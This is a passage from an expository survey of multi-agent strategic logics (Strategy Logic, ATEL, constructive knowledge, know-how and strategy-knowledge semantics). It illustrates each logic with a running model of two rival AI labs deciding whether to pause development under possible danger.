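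In ATL, strategies have no names, so a formula cannot refer to the same strategy twice. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman removed this limit for games between two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended the idea to any number of agents acting at once. Their Strategy Logic (SL) adds three constructions to the temporal operators:

- ∃x φ is true if φ is true for at least one choice of strategy x.
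- ∀x φ is true if φ is true for every choice of strategy x.
- (a, x) φ is true if φ is true once agent a follows strategy x.

Mogavero and colleagues write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ for ∃x and x for ∀x. When every agent has a strategy, only one path is possible, and the temporal operators describe that path. The ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬exposed becomes ∃x ∀y (A, x)(B, y) X ¬exposed.

Separating the choice of a strategy from its use makes new statements possible. Two agents can share a strategy, as in ∃x (A, x)(B, x) X ¬exposed, which means that some single rule avoids the hazard if both labs follow it. This is true at d, where the rule is to pause. The quantifiers can also come in a different order. At d, ∃x ∀y (A, x)(B, y) X matched is false, as before, but ∀y ∃x (A, x)(B, y) X matched is true, because whatever B's strategy is, A has one that matches it.

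SL can also test one strategy against two different rivals. Suppose A wants a strategy that would avoid the hazard if B cooperated, and would keep A from falling behind whatever B did:

∃x ∃y ∀z ((A, x)(B, y) X ¬exposed ∧ (A, x)(B, z) X ¬behind_A)

The variable y stands for a cooperative B, and z for a B that might do anything. At d the formula is false. If x is "pause", A falls behind when B continues. If x is "continue", the labs are exposed even when B pauses. The nearest simple ATL formula, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ¬exposed ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬behind_A, is true at d, because A can use a different strategy for each half, pausing to make the first true and continuing to make the second true. A real lab has to choose one, so someone who read the ATL formula as a description of A's options would wrongly conclude that A could be both cooperative and safe.

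This extra expressive power makes SL much harder to check than ATL*, so Mogavero and colleagues looked for a part of SL that is easier to use. They define a *goal* as a temporal formula together with an assignment of strategies to all the agents. In the *one-goal fragment*, SL[1G], every goal has its own set of quantifiers. The shared rule and both orders of the matching formula belong to this fragment, but the test against two rivals does not, because x appears in two goals.

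SL[1G] can express everything that ATL* can and more, yet Mogavero and colleagues proved that it is no harder to check, because it has a property they call *elementariness*. In ∀y ∃x (A, x)(B, y) γ, the strategy x may depend on B's entire strategy, including what B would do in situations that never arise, but A needs to respond only to B's actions so far. The program can therefore work with actions at one point at a time instead of whole strategies. Formulas with several goals do not in general have this property, because when a formula compares two courses of events, the right choice in one may depend on what a rival would do in the other.

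### Taking the rival's goal into account

ATL assumes that the agents outside a coalition may do anything. Real rivals usually have aims of their own. Goranko and Ju (2022), in *A Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning*, therefore extend Coalition Logic with operators for what one agent can do, given that another is acting to secure a goal. In the notation of Li and Ju (2024), in *Completeness of two fragments of a logic for conditional strategic reasoning*, for coalitions C and D:

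- ⟨C⟩_c(φ; ⟨D⟩ψ), the *cooperative* operator: C has an action that guarantees φ and that also leaves D with an action that guarantees ψ.
- [C]_β(φ; ⟨D⟩ψ), the *reactive* operator: for every action of C that guarantees φ, D has an action that guarantees ψ.
- [C]_α(φ; ⟨D⟩ψ), the *proactive* operator: D has a single action that guarantees ψ alongside every action of C that guarantees φ.

Goranko and Ju illustrate the difference between reactive and proactive ability with two students, Alice and Bob. Alice is coming to campus to meet her supervisor in his office, the library or the café, and Bob wants to meet her. If Bob knows which place she has chosen, he can go there, which is reactive ability. If he doesn't, he needs proactive ability, which means having one plan that works for all three places, such as waiting at the only entrance to the building that contains them.

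Li and Ju illustrate reactive ability with a card game, but the example doesn't separate it from proactive ability. Bob is supposed to need a different card for each of the two cards Alice might play to secure her own win, but one of his cards, numbered (4,4), beats both of hers on the number that counts for him.

The two-lab model separates them. Let ⊤ be a goal that is always achieved, so that B may take either action. At d, [B]_β(⊤; ⟨A⟩matched) is true, because A can match whatever B does. But [B]_α(⊤; ⟨A⟩matched) is false, because no single action of A's matches both of B's. The two formulas differ only in the order of "for every action of B" and "there is an action of A". For competing developers, this order corresponds to monitoring, because a lab can rely on the reactive ability if it sees its rival's choice in time to respond, but needs the proactive one if it must choose without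 seeing it. As Goranko and Ju point out, their formulas do not represent this knowledge, so the modeller has to decide which operator fits.

A lab that knows its rival's goal can sometimes choose its response without seeing the rival's action. Suppose A knows that B will make sure of not falling behind. B can guarantee this only by continuing, so A can match B by continuing too, and [B]_α(¬behind_B; ⟨A⟩matched) is true at d. The result is dCC, which exposes both labs. No other action by A would prevent the exposure, so [B]_β(¬behind_B; ⟨A⟩¬exposed) is false.

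The reactive and proactive operators are misleading when the first agent cannot guarantee its goal. At d, B has no action that guarantees ¬exposed, so the formula [B]_β(¬exposed; ⟨A⟩ψ) is true for every ψ, even an impossible one, just as "if B pauses, then A pauses" is true if B never pauses. The cooperative operator avoids this problem because it requires the first agent to have an action that guarantees its goal.

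That operator can also express the test against two rivals, as ⟨A⟩_c(¬behind_A; ⟨B⟩¬exposed). Li and Ju report that Coalition Logic and ATL cannot express any of the three operators. A small change to the two-lab model shows why ATL cannot express the cooperative one. Suppose A gains a third action, which is to use a device that makes A pause if B pauses in the same round and continue if B continues. The cooperative formula, which was false at d, is now true there because the device guarantees that A does not fall behind, and B can avoid the hazard by pausing.

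But the device does not change the value at d of any ATL formula whose only atomic propositions are exposed and behind_A. Without the device, A could already continue, which always led to a state where exposed is true and behind_A is false. The device leads either to such a state or to the joint pause. A could therefore already guarantee by continuing anything in these terms that it can guarantee with the device. The device adds no new outcomes for B alone or for the two labs together. So no ATL formula in these terms is equivalent to the cooperative formula, because the device does change the cooperative formula's value.

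Logicians call the relation between two such models an *alternating bisimulation*. *Towards a Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning* (Goranko and Ju, 2019) uses a pair of models related this way to show that ATL cannot express a certain conditional formula. We can detect the device with an ATL formula that also refers to the labs' choices, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X matched becomes true, but only if someone has already thought of matching and labelled the states for it.

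Li and Ju's own theorems concern proof rather than model checking. They proved *completeness* for two fragments of the conditional logic that use only the cooperative operator, meaning that every formula of the fragment that is true in all models can be derived from a set of axioms. In 2024 nobody had shown this for the full logic. The missing proof does not affect checks on a finite model such as the two-lab one, because a program can try every combination of actions.

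### Ability, intention and incentive

None of the formulas above depends on the payoffs in the two-lab model. If the lone continuer's payoff under danger rose from 2 to 4, the labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma instead of a coordination problem. Every formula would keep its value, including ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ¬exposed, because the labs could still pause together even though each would now be tempted to continue. Similarly, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X (paused_A ∧ paused_B) is true at n, where there is no danger and neither lab has a reason to pause.

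A negative result must be read with the same care. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬exposed is false at d because B might continue, even if B intends to pause. Goranko and Ju argue that such reasoning seldom applies in practice outside games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It suits a safety engineer who wants a guarantee against the worst case, but it is a poor way to predict what a rival with its own interests will do.

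One way to account for an agent's intentions is to consider only the strategies that fit its goals and plans. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) does this for software agents whose goals and plans are known. Such an agent may still be free to choose which goal to work on and which plan to use, so its behaviour is not fully determined. An AI company's plans are harder to obtain than a program's, so the modeller would have to assume them.

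To describe an agent's incentives, we have to compare what it gets with what it would get by acting differently. Strategy Logic (SL) can express this comparison, and can state that a Nash equilibrium exists, but only after someone has written each agent's goal as a formula. The two-lab model has no atomic proposition stating that A prefers a payoff of 3 to one of 2.

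## What changes when developers must act without seeing everything?

The ATL formulas above treat B as if it could see whether there is danger. The obvious correction is to restore the links ∼_B to the concurrent game structure and add the knowledge operator K_i to the language. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge did this in the early 2000s with alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), which keeps the meanings of K_i from epistemic logic and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ from ATL.

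The combination gives wrong answers. For example, ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X (danger ↔ paused_B) means that B can make sure it pauses if there is danger and continues if there is not. In ATEL this is true at both d and n, because ATL's definition of a strategy allows B to pause at d and continue at n even though B cannot tell the two states apart. Putting K_B in front does not help. Since the formula holds at both states, K_B ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X (danger ↔ paused_B) is also true, so B would know that it can respond correctly to a danger it cannot see.

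Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates the fault with a bank robber. Each morning a guard sets a vault's code to 0 or 1. Later a robber who does not know the code enters one digit, and the wrong digit sets off an alarm. ATEL implies that the robber can open the vault by entering whichever digit is right, and that he knows he can do so before the guard has chosen the code.

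The mistake is easy to repeat. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, point out that another version of ATL includes in its models what agents cannot distinguish but lets their strategies ignore it, which in effect gives them perfect information. The name ATEL is also still in use, and Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, list three programs that implement ATL and ATEL, with applications that include voting protocols and autonomous submarines. Anyone who relies on a result in one of these logics needs to check which strategies its definition allows.

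### Strategies that an agent can follow

The usual repair is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action wherever the agent's observations are the same. For an agent i without memory, a strategy s_i is uniform if

s_i(q) = s_i(q′) whenever q ∼_i q′.

There are four ways to assign pausing and continuing to the states d and n. All four are uniform for A, which can tell the states apart. Only "always pause" and "always continue" are uniform for B. The definition assumes that an agent has the same actions available in states it cannot distinguish, as B does at d and n, because otherwise it could tell the states apart by its available actions.

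With perfect recall, the same condition applies to histories. Two histories look the same to an agent if they have the same length and the agent cannot tell them apart at any step, so agents can count rounds even when they see nothing happen. In a coalition, each member's strategy must be uniform for that member's observations. The definition does not assume that members communicate.

What agents see and what they remember together give four standard settings. Each cell shows what an agent's action may depend on.

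| | Perfect information | Imperfect information |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | the current state | the current observation |
| Perfect recall | all states so far | all observations so far |

Under imperfect information, memory matters for ATL as well as ATL*, whereas under perfect information it mattered only for ATL*. Jamroga's example is a man at a shooting gallery who knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells. He can shoot left, shoot right, or look. With perfect recall, he looks first and then shoots at the cell with the duck. Without memory he cannot plan this, because after he looks, the situation seems the same to him as before, so his strategy makes him look again.

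A memoryless strategy can still depend on what a developer remembers if the modeller includes memories in the states. A lab that has read a test report, for example, is then in a different state from one that has not. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses memoryless strategies on this understanding.

### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing the plan

Suppose the labs want both to pause if there is danger and both to continue if there is not. Let *apt* stand for this goal:

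apt = (danger ∧ paused_A ∧ paused_B) ∨ (¬danger ∧ ¬paused_A ∧ ¬paused_B)

The labs reach the goal from d by both pausing, which leads to dPP, and from n by both continuing, which leads to nCC. In each case, this outcome has the highest combined payoff.

B knows that the actual state is d or n, and that some joint strategy succeeds in either case. But B would have to pause at d and continue at n, which no uniform strategy allows. So B knows that a winning strategy exists but doesn't know of any particular strategy that it wins. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* (about the statement) and the second *de re* (about the thing). B has de dicto knowledge of a winning strategy if, for every state B considers possible, there is a strategy that works there. De re knowledge requires a single strategy that works in all those states.

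A related distinction concerns whose point of view counts:

- C has *objective* ability to achieve γ at q if C has a uniform strategy that makes γ true on every path from q.
- C has *subjective* ability to achieve γ at q if C has a uniform strategy that makes γ true on every path from every state that some member of C cannot distinguish from q.

At d, the labs have the objective ability to reach apt, for example by having A pause only under danger and B always pause. They lack the subjective ability, because the same strategy fails at n, where B would pause while A continued. The objective reading suits an outside observer who knows about the danger and could give each lab its instructions. The subjective reading applies to labs that must find their own plan.

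Jamroga arranges these notions in a sequence, each stronger than the one before. The two-lab model separates most of them.

| What holds at d | Goal: both pause | Goal: apt | Goal: there is danger and both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some joint strategy works, uniform or not | yes | yes | yes |
| Some uniform joint strategy works from d | yes | yes | yes |
| B knows that some uniform joint strategy works | yes | yes | no |
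| There is a uniform joint strategy that B knows to work | yes | no | no |

In the last column, the labs can achieve the goal at d, but B does not know this because the goal is impossible at n. The top two rows agree because the labs act only once, and from a single starting state a uniform strategy can prescribe any combination of first actions. The rows would differ in the robber example. Before the guard chooses, some non-uniform strategy is certain to open the vault, but no uniform strategy is.

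### A message before the choice

Now let A send B one of two messages, "danger" or "clear", before both labs choose. The message always arrives, but it may be false. The labs can then use this joint strategy:

- A sends the true message, then pauses if there is danger and continues if there is not.
- B pauses after "danger" and continues after "clear".

B's part of the strategy is uniform, because B can tell the messages apart. The strategy leads from d to a joint pause and from n to both labs continuing, so the labs now have the subjective ability to reach apt in two steps. In ATL* notation, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X X apt is true at d.

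This depends on A telling the truth, which is part of A's strategy. B alone cannot ensure that it pauses exactly when there is danger, because A, when outside the coalition, may send either message in either state. The formula ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X X (danger ↔ paused_B) is therefore false. Whether A would tell the truth depends on its payoffs, which the formula does not include.

The labs also need to settle on the same strategy. They would do just as well if A sent "clear" when there was danger and "danger" when there wasn't, as long as B also reversed the meanings. If only one lab reversed them, they would fail. Jamroga notes that agents can avoid such mismatches by agreeing beforehand on an order of preference among their joint strategies and always using the highest one that works. In this example, the labs can avoid a mismatch by using the words with their ordinary meanings.

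B can carry out its part without knowing that there is danger. The model contains false warnings, so after reading "danger" B still cannot rule out the state in which A has lied, and K_B danger remains false. B's pause is nevertheless right if A is following the agreed strategy. If A could send only true messages, as with the truthful announcements of dynamic epistemic logic, B would know that there is danger after reading the warning.

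For the same reason, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X apt is false at d, even though ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X X apt is true. The inner ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ requires a new strategy that works in every state the labs consider possible after the message. B must again allow for a lie, and no uniform action of B's works both when the message is true and when it is a lie.

This undermines the method of working backwards from a safe stop, which relied on an equivalence between having a long strategy and being able to build it one step at a time. Under imperfect information, a coalition can have a strategy for the whole course of events and yet seem to lose its ability halfway. The opposite can also happen. Without memory, the man at the gallery can look, and so reach a situation in which he is able to hit the duck, but he has no single strategy that covers both looking and shooting. Jamroga names the loss of this equivalence as one of the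 main reasons that checking algorithms for agents with imperfect information are so difficult to construct.

In *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015) treat a coalition as a group whose members share what they know before acting. They report that this assumption preserves the desirable properties of ability in traditional coalition logics. It is a strong assumption for competitors, because two labs may agree on a joint pause and still keep their test results from each other.

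### Two ways to write "knows how"

ATEL cannot express the difference between the last two rows of the table, even for a single agent and a single step. Jamroga and Ågotnes proposed a remedy in 2007, which they called *constructive knowledge*. In the resulting logic, Constructive Strategic Logic, a formula can be true or false at a whole set of states Q:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at Q if C has one uniform strategy that makes γ true on every path from every state in Q.
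- 𝕂_i φ is true at Q if φ is true at the set of all states that i cannot distinguish from some state in Q.

At d, K_B ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X apt is true because it requires only that A and B have a strategy that ensures apt next at d and a strategy, possibly a different one, that does so at n. This is knowledge de dicto. 𝕂_B ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X apt expresses knowledge de re, and it is false because it requires a single strategy that works at both states. Without a knowledge operator, ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X apt at d expresses objective ability.

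The operator 𝕂 behaves differently from ordinary knowledge when it is applied to a negated formula. The formula 𝕂_B ¬⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X apt is true at d because no single strategy works in both d and n, yet ¬⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X apt is false at d. So 𝕂 violates the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. The first formula means that B cannot identify a plan that works, not that B knows there is no plan. The principle still holds for formulas of the form 𝕂_i ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ.

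Constructive knowledge also shows who in a group can identify the plan. At d, 𝕂_A ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X apt is true, so A could be what Jamroga calls a leader and tell B what to do. The labs would also find the plan if they pooled their information, but they do not both know it separately, and it is not common knowledge. The planners may also be outsiders. In another of Jamroga's examples, a company wants to enter a market but cannot recognise the market conditions. One expert can recognise only an oligopoly and another only a bad market. When the market suits small firms, neither expert can recommend a strategy alone, but together they can rule out the other two conditions and find a strategy that succeeds. Outside evaluators with partial evidence about a danger could be in the same position.

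*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) instead gives know-how its own operator. Its example is a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She has a strategy for reaching prosperity and knows that she has one, but does not know which road to take. If S_C means "coalition C has a strategy", H_C means "C knows how" and K_a means "a knows", her situation is S_a p ∧ K_a S_a p ∧ ¬H_a p, where a is the traveller and p is the outcome that she reaches prosperity. B is in the same position when its goal is to pause if and only if there is danger.

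H_C φ is true at a state if one joint action of C leads to φ from every state that C's members cannot distinguish using all their information together. The logic covers one step at a time and has a complete set of axioms, among them:

- H_C φ → S_C φ. A coalition that knows how to do something can do it.
- ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬H_C φ. A coalition that does not know how to do something has distributed knowledge of this.
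- H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_{C∪D} ψ), if C and D have no members in common. Coalitions can combine their know-how.

For example, A knows how to ensure that if B pauses, both pause, because A can do this by pausing itself. B knows how to pause, so together they know how to bring about a joint pause.

For a coalition, however, H can be true even when some members do not know what to do. The labs' combined information distinguishes d from n, so H_{A,B} apt is true at d without any message, even though B does not know whether to pause. Naumov and Tao chose distributed knowledge with groups such as expert panels in mind, whose members combine what they know to develop a strategy. For rival developers, H_{A,B} apt is better read as "the labs would know how if they shared their information". The logic also assumes that agents remember only what the current state records. *Strategic Coalitions with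 Perfect Recall* (2017) treats know-how for agents who remember the past.

### Why no program can check every model

Combining imperfect information with perfect recall makes model checking *undecidable*, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every finite model and every ATL formula. Researchers had long cited unpublished work by Yannakakis for this result. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) found no formal proof in print and gave one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

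Their proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a finite list of rules to read and write symbols, one cell at a time, on a tape of unlimited length. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will eventually halt (the halting problem). For any machine M, Dima and Ţiplea construct a finite game structure with three agents in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could check this formula in every case would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

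Since the game structure is finite, the tape has to be stored in the agents' histories. Agent 3's early choices determine whether a run of the game represents a certain cell of the tape or the gap between two neighbouring cells. Agents 1 and 2 see different traces of those choices. Agent 1 cannot tell the run for a cell from the run for the gap on its right, and agent 2 cannot tell the run for that gap from the run for the next cell. These links form a chain along the whole tape, alternating between the two agents, much like the chain of confirmations in the electronic mail game.

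Suppose M is reading cell 5 and its rules require a move to the right.

1. In the run for cell 5, agent 1 must choose the action that represents this move. Any other action leads to an error state, where ok is false.
2. The run for the gap after cell 5 looks the same to agent 1, so a uniform strategy prescribes the same action there. That run enters a state that records the move.
3. In this state, agent 2 must choose a matching action to avoid an error. The run for cell 6 looks the same to agent 2, so agent 2 takes the action there too.
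4. The run for cell 6 now records that M has arrived.

Only one of these runs takes place, and the runs do not affect each other. But a strategy must specify actions for all of them, and uniformity forces it to reproduce M's computation step by step. If M halts, the agents eventually have no safe action. If M never halts, they can continue forever, and because they have perfect recall, the number of histories they can distinguish has no limit.

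Dima and Ţiplea show that the winning strategies are computable when they exist. They attribute the difficulty to the two agents having overlapping observations, with neither agent seeing everything the other sees. Rival developers with private evidence are in a broadly similar position.

The result rules out a general method that would work for all races in which developers remember an unlimited past and each sees things that the other does not. Some long races may still be open to analysis, and we can still check the two-lab model, which ends after one choice, or two steps with the message.

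### Which restrictions fit rival developers?

Checking becomes possible again if the modeller restricts the agents' memory or information. The simplest restriction is to remove memory. Each agent then has finitely many strategies, and a program can try them all. "Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall" (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) notes that bounded memory reduces to the memoryless case.

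A developer with no memory is implausible, since companies keep records of their own tests and of their rivals' conduct. A limit on how much a strategy can take into account is more plausible. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, considers memoryless strategies too weak to describe what agents can do and unlimited memory too strong. As an alternative, he describes *natural strategies*, which are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent applies the first rule whose condition holds. When the agent has imperfect information, the conditions concern what it knows, and a formula can limit the length of the list. A company policy that pairs test results with responses has much the same form.

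If a program finds a memoryless uniform strategy that guarantees a safe outcome, the guarantee also holds for agents with perfect recall, who can ignore what they remember. But if the program finds none, a strategy that uses more memory might still work, so a failed search is weak evidence that two labs cannot coordinate.

The second restriction leaves memory unlimited but requires *hierarchical information*, meaning that the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as those below it. Berthon and colleagues proved that ATL* is then decidable, although the computing time can be enormous. The two-lab model satisfies this condition because A sees everything B sees and the danger as well. Real developers are unlikely to satisfy it, since each has internal test results that the other lacks. Adding an inspector who saw both developers' results would not create a hierarchy, because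 neither developer would see everything the other sees.

Berthon and colleagues also allow the hierarchy to change over time, so one lab could know more this year and the other next year, but at every moment one of them would have to know everything relevant that the other knew. They also cite a result for games in which the hierarchy may lapse for a while but always returns, as might happen if labs disclosed all their evidence at intervals. That result applies only when every agent can tell whether the goal has been met. B could not tell whether apt had been met unless the disclosures also revealed whether there was danger.

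Checking is also decidable if all members of a coalition have the same information, either because they see the same things or because they share what they see. Competitors will not share everything, but this condition covers only the facts in the model. If the model contains evidence of danger but no trade secrets, it is enough for the labs to share that evidence.

Making all actions public also avoids the problem. Suppose every agent sees every action and nothing happens by chance. The starting state and the actions then determine everything that follows, so agents can be uncertain only about where they started. If there are finitely many starting states, their uncertainty can take only finitely many forms, however long the history, so a program can track it. The two-lab model meets this condition too, since both labs see both choices afterwards. In Dima and Ţiplea's construction, by contrast,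 agents 1 and 2 cannot see all of agent 3's choices.

For real developers, the condition holds for only some actions. Everyone can see the release of a model, but a training run, or a decision not to start one, is usually visible only to the company responsible.

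## Can a formula say that one developer knows, or hides, a plan?

When B sees A pause in the two-lab model, B still does not know whether there is danger, because what it sees fits both dPP and nPP. But suppose A follows a *careful rule* of pausing under danger and continuing otherwise. If B knew this, it could rule out nPP, since A would not have paused there. So what B learns from A's actions depends on whether B knows A's strategy, as well as on what B sees.

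*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) distinguishes two ways to define knowledge when some agent b is following a strategy. Under the *uninformed semantics*, agent a knows φ if φ is true in every history that looks the same to a as the actual one, including histories in which b does not follow its strategy. Under the *informed semantics*, only histories in which b follows its strategy count. If A follows the careful rule, K_B danger is false at dPP under the uninformed semantics and true under the informed one.

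It is not always obvious which definition a work uses. Every extension of ATL or Strategy Logic (SL) with knowledge that Maubert and Murano knew of used the uninformed semantics. Work on *distributed synthesis* looks for strategies that make a system of several components meet a specification. It used the informed semantics, because it evaluates the specification only on runs in which the components follow those strategies. The choice affects what a program can decide. For systems with perfect recall and hierarchical information, synthesis from specifications about knowledge is decidable under the uninformed semantics but undecidable under the informed one.

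Neither definition fits rival developers. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) point out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* that the informed semantics makes all strategies common knowledge. B would then know how A would respond to every possible test result. Under the uninformed semantics, B could draw no conclusions even from a rule that A had published. Real developers know parts of each other's plans. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, rivals learned one part of its strategy, but not what it would do if the evaluators found a danger. In *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021) offer an intermediate approach, in which the modeller specifies whose strategies each agent knows.

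### Strategies as part of the state

Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, add the strategies to the model's states. Each state records the facts, what each agent observes and which strategy each agent is following. Agents choose their strategies at the start and keep to them. The name σ(A) refers to A's strategy, and the logic treats it like an extra agent whose only information is what that strategy is. The operator for distributed knowledge can then combine this information with B's:

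- K_B φ means that B's observations establish φ.
- D_{B,σ(A)} φ means that B's observations and A's strategy together establish φ.

If A follows the careful rule, K_B danger is false at dPP and D_{B,σ(A)} danger is true. The second formula describes what B could work out if it knew A's strategy, whether or not B does know it. Another formula expresses that B knows the strategy:

∃x (e_{σ(A)}(x) ∧ K_B e_{σ(A)}(x))

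Here x stands for a state, and e_{σ(A)}(x) means that A's present strategy is the same as its strategy in x. The formula is true if B knows that A is following the strategy it is in fact following. (The general version in the paper has σ(i) where its explanation requires σ(j).)

In the two-lab model, A can pause or continue at each of d and n, which gives it four strategies. If B considers all four possible, it can rule out only "always continue" when it sees A pause, and only "always pause" when it sees A continue. So when A continues, B cannot tell a lab that ignores danger from a careful one that has found none.

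One of Huang and van der Meyden's examples shows why this matters for security. A sender has a secret bit s, and an encryptor sees s and a key bit k. The encryptor puts either s ⊕ k or s ⊕ k′ on a public channel. Here k′ is the opposite of k, and ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver sees the channel and the key, but an eavesdropper sees only the channel.

If the encryptor always uses k, the receiver can recover s. The eavesdropper learns nothing even if it knows the strategy, because either value on the channel could come from either value of s. If the encryptor instead uses k when k is 0 and k′ when k is 1, it always combines s with 0, so the channel carries s itself. An eavesdropper that doesn't know this strategy cannot deduce the secret, because as far as it can tell, the encryptor might always use k. But an eavesdropper that knows the strategy, perhaps because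 it planted a virus in the encryptor, can read the secret directly. Both methods would therefore pass a check that uses only K_eavesdropper, but the second would fail a check that uses D_{eavesdropper,σ(encryptor)}.

The logic can also express Wittbold and Johnson's stricter standard, *nondeducibility on strategies*. It requires everything an eavesdropper might observe to be compatible with every strategy of the party it is watching. The two-lab model does not meet this standard, because seeing a pause rules out the strategy "always continue".

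The agents in this logic act and reason using only their current observations. Huang and van der Meyden note that model checking would be undecidable if agents had perfect recall.

### Knowing that a rival knows the plan

A may want its pause to serve as a warning. For that, B must know A's rule, and A must know that B knows it. Sierra Miranda and Studer represent such knowledge by an *information perspective*, which is a set of words made of agents' names:

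- BA means that B knows A's strategy.
- ABA means that A knows that B knows A's strategy.
- BABA means that B knows that A knows that B knows A's strategy.

Agents always know their own strategies. A *truthful* perspective contains ABA only if it also contains BA, since A cannot know something false. A's strategy is common knowledge between A and B if the perspective contains every such word that ends in A.

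A state now consists of the agents' strategies, a perspective and the history so far. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every state that fits what the agent has observed, the strategies it knows, and what it knows about who else knows which strategies.

Their main example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players must lay cards in order, starting with a 1, and can give each other only a few hints. In a simplified version with players a, b and c, player b holds a playable 1 and c holds a 2. Telling c about the 2, a move called a *finesse*, is better for player a than telling b about the 1. Player b infers from the hint that she must hold the 1, and b and c then play both cards using only one hint.

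The inference depends on a's strategy, which is to give c the hint if b has a 1 and otherwise to tell b that she has no 1.

1. If the perspective contains ba, then b knows after the hint to c that she has a 1.
2. If it does not, b must allow for a strategy that gives c the hint in either case, so she does not know.
3. If it also contains aba, a knows before giving the hint that b will understand it. If it contains ba but not aba, b will still understand, but a does not know this and cannot safely rely on the move.

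A careful pause works the same way in the two-lab model. If the perspective contains BA, B knows of the danger once it has seen the pause. If the perspective also contains ABA, the formula K_A X K_B danger is true at d, so A knows in advance that its pause will warn B. B chooses at the same moment as A, so the warning comes too late to affect that choice, but it could guide B in a model with further rounds.

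Sierra Miranda and Studer also consider a *consensus* problem. Two agents start with the values 0 and 1, and this is common knowledge. Agent a then settles on a final value by taking either the minimum or the maximum, without announcing which. If a takes the minimum, the result is 0, and this result is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is common knowledge. If a word such as "baba" is missing from the perspective, the corresponding level of "b knows that a knows that b knows" is missing too.

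This applies to a choice that the other agent cannot see, such as a lab's internal decision to stop a training run. In the two-lab model both labs see both choices, so a pause becomes common knowledge whether or not anyone knows the strategies. But by the same argument, the danger is common knowledge after a careful pause if and only if A's rule is common knowledge. A published rule and a visible pause could therefore have the same effect as a truthful announcement, without A having to disclose its evidence.

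Under this definition, an agent that does not know a rival's strategy also considers it possible that it does know the strategy, so it may not know that it is ignorant. The fourth S5 property therefore fails, but it holds if all strategies are common knowledge.

Model checking is decidable for formulas built from K and X, even though a perspective can contain infinitely many words. A formula with k nested knowledge operators depends only on words of up to k + 2 letters, and the number of nested X operators limits how many steps ahead the program must check. This argument does not work for common knowledge, which depends on words of every length, and Sierra Miranda and Studer leave that case open. Their language also has no operator for "there is a strategy", so it can describe what follows from A's plan but not whether A has a plan that would work. They leave the extension to SL for later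 work.

### Advance word of a rival's move

Knowing a rival's strategy is different from knowing its next action. A spy might report that A will pause tomorrow without learning why. Someone who has read A's published policy might know the rule for pausing but not the test results that will trigger a pause.

Naumov and Yuan (2019), in *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, write [C]_I φ for "coalition C knows how to achieve φ in one step if it learns beforehand what every agent in I will do". This means that for every joint action of I, C has a single reply that leads to φ, whatever the remaining agents do, in every state that C's members cannot tell apart from the actual one by pooling their information. Goranko and Ju's reactive operator also lets one side reply to the other's action, but it does not require the same reply to work in all of these indistinguishable states.

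Naumov and Yuan's example is the Battle of the Atlantic. A British convoy and a German submarine each choose a route, and the convoy is lost if they choose the same one. If the British can read German messages, they can take a different route. Suppose instead that there are three routes and only the Russians know which one is mined. The British can still avoid the submarine, but they may sail into the mines. So [British]_Germans(convoy safe) is false, even though a safe route always exists. But [British, Russians]_Germans(convoy safe) is true, because the two allies together know which route the submarine will take and which is mined.

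In the two-lab model, [B]_∅(paused_A ↔ paused_B) is false at d, because B must choose without knowing what A will do. When B has advance intelligence of A's choice, [B]_A(paused_A ↔ paused_B) is true, because copying A works at both d and n.

B still does not learn whether there is danger. The formula [B]_A(danger ↔ paused_B) is false at d because A can also pause at n in the model, so B cannot infer the state from the news that A will pause. B also needs to know A's rule. The following table assumes that A follows the careful rule.

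| What B knows about A before choosing | Can B be sure to match A? | Does B know whether there is danger? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| A's strategy | no | no |
| A's action | yes | no |
| both | yes | yes |

We can express the last row in Naumov and Yuan's logic by deleting the arrows that break A's rule: those from d on which A continues and those from n on which A pauses. A can then pause only at d, and [B]_A(danger ↔ paused_B) becomes true. But every agent in these logics knows the graph, so the deletion makes A's rule common knowledge and brings back the informed semantics.

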